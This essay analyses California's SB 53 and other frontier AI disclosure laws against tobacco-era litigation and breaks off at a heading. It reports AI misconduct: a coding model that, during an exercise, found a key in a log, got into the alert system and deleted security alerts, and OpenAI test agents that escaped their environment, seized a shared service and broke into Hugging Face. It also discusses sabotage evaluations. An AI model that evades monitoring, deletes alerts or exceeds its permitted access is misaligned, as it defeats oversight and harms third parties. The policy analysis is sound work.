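# Safety disclosure and incident reporting laws for frontier AI: can they expose danger before harm?

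## What discovery exposed about tobacco, and what AI disclosure laws offer instead

Safety disclosure laws for frontier AI require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the risk of disaster, and to tell a government office when something goes seriously wrong. The European Union included similar requirements in its AI Act in 2024. California enacted the first such state law in the US, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

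The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The duties apply even if no such incident has happened before.

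All four laws rely on compelled self-reporting, a legal duty on a company to tell the public or a regulator about its own risks, failures or incidents. The weakness is that the company writes the report and may leave things out. Cigarettes are the usual example, because the public learned from lawsuits, long after the harm, what the manufacturers knew. Whether self-reporting could expose such information early enough to prevent a disaster depends on exactly what the lawsuits did.

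### How the cigarette companies' files came out

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit, between filing and trial, in which each side can force the other to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. One side's lawyers send written requests, the other side searches its files or objects, and a judge settles disputes.

Smokers first sued tobacco companies in 1954. Walburn (1999), one of the lawyers who later sued for Minnesota, recalls in the memoir *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* that the companies produced virtually no internal papers in discovery from the 1950s through the 1970s. The personal-injury suits of the 1980s brought out about 1.7 million pages.

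The breakthrough came from a leak in 1994. That spring the chief executives of the seven largest tobacco companies swore to Congress that cigarettes were not addictive. Less than a month later, according to the encyclopedia article *Documents*, a box of confidential papers from one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, reached the University of California, San Francisco. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had copied them. According to the University of California Press blurb for *The Cigarette Papers*, the box held about 4,000 pages and the sender gave the name "Mr. Butts". Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back and lost.

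One of them was a memo of July 17, 1963 by the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, about the Surgeon General's forthcoming report. Yeaman wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* prints that line beside the executives' 1994 denials. The committee writing the report had asked the industry for whatever it knew, but the companies withheld their nicotine research. No Surgeon General's report declared nicotine addictive until 1988.

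Yeaman was not alone. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995, analysed the leaked papers and concluded that Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine is addictive and tobacco smoke is carcinogenic. It also found that company lawyers had steered scientists away from certain lines of research, which makes little sense if the company really doubted the danger. A companion paper, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), traced internal research and comment from 1962 to 1984 in which staff consistently treated nicotine as the drug that explained why people smoke.

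Minnesota's lawyers still saw a need to search for more documents after the leak, though some other lawyers did not. In 1994 the state and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the industry, and over four years they made it hand over about 35 million pages. These included a survey of the research on smoking and lung cancer that Allen Rodgman, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote in September 1955. One study in the survey put the lung cancer risk of people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day at roughly 50 times that of nonsmokers. Industry lawyers kept the survey in their files for forty years. The pages also included a report by three British scientists who toured the American companies in 1958 and found that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The industry kept that report to itself for almost forty years.

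Minnesota settled in May 1998, near the end of the trial. Later that year the attorneys general of 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major tobacco companies. The companies had to put the documents from these cases on public websites. In 2002 the UCSF Library built a permanent archive from these documents, starting with 40 million pages.

The federal government had brought its own suit, *United States v. Philip Morris*, in 1999, alleging one long joint fraud under a racketeering statute. Judge Gladys Kessler heard nine months of evidence and ruled for the government on August 17, 2006. According to the Department of Justice's 2010 brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, Kessler dated the scheme to a 1953 meeting of five company presidents. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers nationwide, taking the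 position that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. By then they had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, but they held to that position for more than forty years.

On appeal, the companies made legal arguments but did not challenge Kessler's findings of fact. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld most of the judgment in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009). Kessler had not given the government everything it asked for, finding, for instance, that it failed to prove the companies deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes.

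The public knew that smoking kills before most of the company documents came out. Epidemiologists had shown it without access to company files, and even Rodgman's 1955 survey compiled existing studies. The files added proof of what the companies themselves believed while they denied it, and a good deal about nicotine that outsiders had not worked out.

### Six features of discovery

Six features of discovery explain that record, and they are a usable standard for judging any law that tries to expose danger by other means.

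1. An adversary chooses the questions. The tobacco companies objected to almost every request Minnesota made, and their lawyers professed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The most useful thing Minnesota asked for was the set of indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of their own files, which showed where to look. Getting them took sixteen months and eight orders from the trial court, and the companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court. No company would have volunteered them.

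2. The company must produce original documents. A statement for outsiders contains what its authors want outsiders to believe, while a note to a colleague may contain what they think. Walburn describes a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, with instructions to ship documents to Cologne, where the company had a laboratory, and to destroy others. The price of originals is bulk. Minnesota's lawyers read the 35 million pages one at a time, including thousands about tobacco beetles, and kept one or two per cent.

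3. Witnesses testify under oath. This does less than one might hope. Asked about the note, Osdene invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified at the 1998 trial to not knowing whether smoking had killed anybody. But sworn answers commit a witness to a position, and a lawyer holding the company's own papers can then take it apart.

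4. Courts punish concealment. Minnesota's judges forced out about 40,000 documents that the companies had withheld as confidential legal advice. Many were science that had merely passed through lawyers' hands, and others lost their protection because they related to a crime or fraud. In the federal case, Philip Morris and its parent deleted emails every month for at least two years after an order to preserve them. In July 2004, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, Kessler fined the two companies $2.75 million and barred the eleven managers responsible from testifying. Kessler declined to presume the worst about the contents of the emails, since nobody could know what they had held. For a company of that size the fine was small, and the emails stayed lost.

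5. The record can become public. Nothing in discovery guarantees this. The tobacco papers are public because Minnesota and the other states made it a term of settlement, and because Kessler's judgment extended the duty to 2021. Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues (2009), in *Open doorway to truth*, put the total released under the two 1998 settlements at about 70 million pages and knew of no comparable archive. Even so, the researchers behind *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of the industry's dealings with an Institute of Medicine committee, found that the companies were still withholding drafts as privileged or confidential.

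6. It comes after harm. Forty years separate the first smoker's lawsuit from the Minnesota suit, and people went on taking up smoking throughout. Walburn argues that the litigation would have gone quite differently if plaintiffs had held these papers in the 1950s. That is an advocate's view, though a hard one to dispute.

### Why the tobacco route is hard to follow for AI

A lawsuit for damages needs an injured plaintiff. Sick smokers or their families brought the early tobacco suits, and states sued over what they had paid for smokers' treatment. Someone who fears that next year's AI model will help a stranger make a pathogen has lost nothing yet, so a judge would probably dismiss the case before discovery began.

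Tobacco lawyers could also learn from forty years of defeats, because cigarettes kill people separately and over decades, so there was always another plaintiff. The AI laws concern single incidents with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Even the first successful suit over such an incident would come after the event that the legislators wanted to prevent.

Tobacco plaintiffs and legislators also had outside evidence of harm. By the mid-1950s independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. Plaintiffs therefore knew what to look for in the companies' files, and legislators could count the deaths. A legislature acting early on catastrophic AI risk has no deaths to count and no epidemiological studies, and much of its evidence comes from the developers. In April 2025,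 for example, OpenAI chose to publish its assessment that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which is how outsiders learned of it.

A government can sue over deception without first finding someone who was harmed. In the federal tobacco case, the judge dismissed the government's claims for medical costs in 2000 but let the racketeering claims proceed, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* page. Such a suit needs a false statement, and disclosure laws may help indirectly by making companies put statements on the record. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a false statement or breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the suit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The suit would open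 the company's files to discovery even if nobody had been hurt yet, but the Attorney General would still need some reason to suspect the statement.

Officials can sometimes obtain evidence without a lawsuit by issuing an investigative demand, which is a regulator's or prosecutor's binding order for documents or testimony, such as a subpoena. As in discovery, an adversary asks the questions and gets the original documents. Officials can issue the demand before harm occurs if they have the power to do so and know enough to use it.

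### How the California Report used the tobacco story

California's legislators took up disclosure partly because a group of scholars told them what had happened with tobacco. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill, and asked three academic leaders what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June 2025. SB 53 followed within months and drew on the report's recommendations.

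Bommasani and colleagues treat cigarettes as a case of privileged information, in which the companies knew more about the risk than anyone else and spent decades obscuring the public evidence. Litigation eventually forced the companies to reveal the facts, but only after a public health crisis, and their settlement payments were an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. AI developers likewise know the most about their own models, so Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers and outside experts to have that knowledge early. They also argue to AI developers that those with sound practices, openly documented and independently checked, would have less to fear from lawsuits.

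They do not claim that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and they point out that many of those companies have called for transparency and published their own safety frameworks. They also do not think disclosure is enough, because tobacco companies managed to confuse the public about findings that were already in print. So they call for independent verification of what developers claim, along with protection for whistleblowers. The Brown & Williamson leak is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers.

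They answer the objection that nobody has yet seen a catastrophe by saying that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive harm. Harm can be predicted before anyone observes it, but physicists understand nuclear weapons very well, while AI, as they acknowledge, still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They also note that models can often detect when they are being tested, so test results may understate the danger. The tobacco comparison is weaker here. Tobacco companies hid what their employees Rodgman and Yeaman knew, but an AI company may have nothing incriminating in its files because nobody there has found the problem, in which case neither a subpoena nor a reporting duty would reveal it.

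The comparison holds where the company knows of the danger, and the four laws are meant to obtain that knowledge sooner. They do without an opposing party's questions, at least at first, in exchange for a chance to act before the harm. The table uses four terms from the laws. A frontier AI framework is the published document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies the release of a new frontier model. A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event that the state laws require developers to report. The EU's counterpart is the serious incident, which the AI Act defines by a list of harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment.

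| Law | Who it covers | What they publish | What they report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Frontier AI framework (large developers); transparency reports | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use (large developers) | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | January 1, 2026 |
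| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same thresholds, chiefly large ones | Frontier AI framework; transparency reports | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above the same thresholds, chiefly large ones | Frontier AI framework; transparency reports | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | Passed in 2026 |
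| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Summary of training content; most safety documents go to the regulator | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

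## California's SB 53: what companies must publish and report

SB 53 is a much milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill carried by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to follow safety procedures before training, undergo an annual outside audit, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law firm ZwillGen lists all of these among the requirements SB 53 leaves out, along with penalties set as a percentage of computing costs. SB 1047 would also have prohibited some deployments and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026).

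Critics of the shutdown requirement called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They had a point about open models, since a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. In his veto statement, Newsom called for regulation informed by evidence about where AI systems were heading, which led to the working group that made the tobacco comparison.

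In July 2025, the month after the working group reported, Wiener announced an expanded SB 53 in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill still resembled SB 1047 in some respects. Independent audits would have begun in 2030, and the maximum penalty was $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but they would not have been required to have that ability.

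Those provisions were also gone by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also moved risk assessments of models that companies use internally from public disclosure to confidential summaries. But at least one change broadened the bill. An earlier analysis by the same committee put the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, while the final law counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

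Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after the tech industry lobbied. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" a year after signing the bill.

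### The framework and the transparency report

The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is sixteen pages long, and the central duty takes up less than one of them. A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
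- setting the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying mitigations when a model reaches a threshold
- reviewing those assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering
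- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company internally so that all this happens
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A company can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by describing a policy of rarely using them. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risks.

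A company must comply with the framework it publishes and can be penalized up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in it, so the company in effect writes part of the law that applies to it. This makes precise commitments more useful to outsiders but riskier for the company, and a careful lawyer would presumably recommend making fewer of them.

The law also does not stop a company from lowering its own standards. A company must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not require approval or advance notice. Read literally, it allows a company to change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and tell the public three weeks later.

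SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the term may suggest. The harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The list does not include political manipulation campaigns, however large. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and falls in share prices.

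A company must publish the transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A company can put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that the main developers already published with their models, so the new burden on them is small.

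SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company or that outsiders receive mainly to evaluate it. A developer's most capable model may therefore be used internally for months without a report, or indefinitely if it is never released.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not assign any official to check redactions, but the five-year rule means the Attorney General could still find the missing passage after filing suit.

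### Internal models and false statements

A large developer must send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing. Cal OES must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

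The duty to send the state summaries of risk assessments is the most forward-looking in SB 53. If a developer learned that an unreleased model could design a pathogen, the state would hear of it within about three months. But the law lets companies choose their tests, and a company that has not tested for a danger has nothing to summarise. Companies also need not attach the underlying results.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

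The tobacco executives who told Congress in 1994 that cigarettes were not addictive might have violated such a ban, given what was in their companies' files. A company that kept quiet would face less legal risk, because an omission counts only if it makes something the company published misleading or if the law required the missing item.

Whistleblower protection for employees who work on these risks is a separate provision.

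### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents is the one most people would expect to work as an early warning. Its definition has four parts:

| Critical safety incident | Does it need actual injury? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Yes: death or bodily injury must result |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Harm must occur, but it can be property damage alone |
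| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes: it must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most dangerous model in the world, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt. The same would apply if the developer lost control of a model and it copied itself onto other companies' computers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and the incident fell outside California's reporting rules.

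Deception by a model is the only incident reportable before harm occurs, and it must meet two conditions. First, it must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. This is reasonable, since companies would otherwise have to report every successful safety experiment. Second, it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer is the first to judge. An engineer who catches a model tampering with its own monitoring logs would have to persuade colleagues that the episode showed such an increase in risk, and most of them could find a less alarming explanation.

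A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds involve harm that has occurred before the deadline begins to run.

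Cal OES's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A one-paragraph report would meet these requirements. A company that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same confidential portal as developers, as described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES and the Attorney General can share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

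The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries because both are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which journalists would normally use to request them. Legislators justified the exemption in the statute by saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Few companies train models of this size, so the yearly report may have to contain little detail to conceal their identities.

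### Who can enforce it

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes false statements, does not follow its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, or fails to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions, so a member of the public who thinks a framework is a sham can complain but cannot use them to take the company to court.

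The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but this part of the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

Even for the smallest of the large developers, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine. Still, $1 million is less than half of what Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris and its parent for deleting emails.

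### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, together with its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. That label comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which classifies dangerous capabilities and sets out the safeguards each level needs.

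A few days later the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken those rules. The dispute was over what the framework requires when a model is rated High in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework called for special safeguards against misalignment in such models, meaning acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

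OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. But OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card released with the model.

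Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous, but Encode had sponsored SB 53 and is hardly neutral. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it dates from April 2025, before both the dispute and the law. It interpreted cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment and did not mention autonomy as a further condition, which favours the Midas Project. But it also tied these safeguards to large-scale internal deployment and added "probably", so a careful reader with no stake in the matter was already unsure what OpenAI had promised.

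The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. Some results in OpenAI's full card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, suggest that the model can work on its own for a while. It completed 80 per cent of the scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, against about 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". In one exercise the model set off security alerts, found a key left in a log, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts.

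However, a model can improve without reaching a threshold. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project emphasized this limitation, arguing that OpenAI could not prove the absence of an ability it could not measure, especially when an earlier, weaker model had already led global rankings for autonomous tasks.

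The card also included test results on sabotage, one of the harms the disputed safeguards are meant to guard against. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm. However, the tasks were short, Apollo told the model to commit sabotage, and the model's rate of covert deception stayed low.

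The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument about the framework's text, while the dispute over the model's abilities is unresolved. OpenAI could have avoided both disputes by writing the autonomy condition into its framework and publishing a justification within 30 days, as SB 53 allows.

Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework, which contained the promise, and the system card, which they could compare with it. SB 53 was only partly responsible for this, because OpenAI was already publishing such documents before any law required it. The law made a mismatch between them a possible violation, which a small nonprofit could then report to the Attorney General.

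The Midas Project was unable to check much of what OpenAI said. OpenAI's reply rested on the proxy tests and on the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members outsiders could not question. The card's account of the cyber safeguards summarized an internal Safeguards Report and left out details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication, including some that attackers might use. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff would first have requested that report and the emails of the people who decided that the misalignment safeguards did not apply.

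The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over the February accusation appears to have followed. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI later in 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, but the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

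### Are companies complying, and with what?

OpenAI faced a second accusation in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, the company had undertaken to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project now alleged at least three violations in 2026.

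This case looks stronger than the first. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, and their results. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers, but if it did and left them out, the reports were incomplete, and if it did not, it seems to have broken the framework.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. The old evaluations may therefore count as the new assessments. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, and a model evading its developer's control is one of the three dangers SB 53 covers.

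Both disputes concern OpenAI and were raised by the same small nonprofit, so they are too little evidence to judge how well developers in general comply. OpenAI may be worse at complying than its competitors, or its written promises may be easier to check. The first official summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so the public has no state figures on whether anyone has filed an incident report.

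There also seems to be no published study that grades how specific the 2026 frameworks are. The best evidence concerns OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and said some of the same criticisms applied to other AI companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the new framework wasn't much of a commitment and noted how little it contained about the tests themselves.

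Under SB 53, OpenAI could still make the same cuts today if it published the new version and a justification by the law's deadline. It could probably drop manipulation without legal difficulty, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it. The public would get an explanation it could dispute, which it had no right to in 2025.

### A way to gather evidence, or a record of intentions?

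Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend it as a first step. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents disclosure as a source of information for later AI policy.

The fullest version of this case is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven other co-writers. It argues that AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, while government bodies check their claims.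 The title phrase comes from the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues.

This is a good argument for disclosure but a generous description of SB 53, which relies heavily on trust and provides for very little verification. Cal OES must review incident reports, but the act does not empower it to inspect a company, order a test or demand the data behind a summary. Ziosi et al. partly concede this, since they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how detailed the frameworks should be as an open question, almost a year after companies had to start publishing them.

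The report's writers have inside knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. One now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Critics point first to SB 53's lack of verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaints fit that prediction fairly well. The group also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Stanford Law School analysis found that SB 53 matched a set of AI governance principles only partially or vaguely at best, on the grounds that the law produces a "disclosure of intentions" and no proof that a company can carry them out or has done so.

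Both sides want verification, but they disagree about whether disclosure is worth having without it in the meantime. The February complaint suggests that it has some value, because the public learned before anyone had been hurt that OpenAI and its critics read the same safety rule differently. The public did not learn who was right about the model. California has since moved towards the critics. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include mandatory independent testing.

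### SB 53 against the six features of discovery

1. An adversary chooses the questions: no. Legislators chose ten topics for the framework and four items for an incident report, and the company decides what to write under each. Cal OES has no power under the act to send follow-up questions. The Midas Project played the adversary's part in public, but OpenAI was free to answer as much or as little as it liked.

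2. The company must produce original documents: no. The state and the public get frameworks, reports and summaries that the company wrote for them. The act requires a company to keep the full text of anything it redacts, but contains no similar rule for the test results and internal messages behind a summary. Those could be gone by the time anybody sues.

3. Witnesses testify under oath: no. No executive has to sign or swear to anything. The ban on false statements is a partial substitute, since it also commits the company to a position that the Attorney General can later test against its files.

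4. Courts punish concealment: weakly. A court can fine a large developer for failing to report an incident or for misleading the public. The Attorney General has to find out first, and a company that calculates coldly may decide that $1 million is a tolerable price for silence about something that would cost it far more.

5. The record can become public: about half of it. Frameworks and transparency reports go straight onto the company's website, without the years of litigation it took to open the tobacco files. Incident reports and internal-use summaries stay with the state, and those are the documents in which a company would have to describe an actual failure.

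6. It comes after harm: mostly not, and this is the law's real advantage over discovery. A framework exists before a model does any damage, a transparency report comes out no later than the model, and the internal-use summaries can reach the state earlier still. Incident reports are the exception, because three of the four kinds become due only once harm has occurred.

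## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which California's law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking to measure what they could do. Nobody told the agents to attack a real company. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

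SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell California anything about the incident. Yet the incident was a fair test of the law, because the agents belonged to one of the few companies it covers and the damage was small enough that everyone could still learn from it.

### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the irregular activity back to May 12. That day, an agent that was supposed to work alone in a training run left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent both leaving notes and reaching the internet.

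According to OpenAI's 37-page technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out, and OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

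| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of it | OpenAI, in August |
| June 27 | Staff investigate an alert and let the test run continue | OpenAI, in August |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI repairs the shared service and resumes testing | OpenAI, in August |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 16 |
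| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI, July 21 |
| August 10 | A Cal OES official says the incident fell below the reporting threshold | A state legislative hearing |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, publish another | The reports themselves |

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not know that it was the attacker. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

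### Did it count as a critical safety incident?

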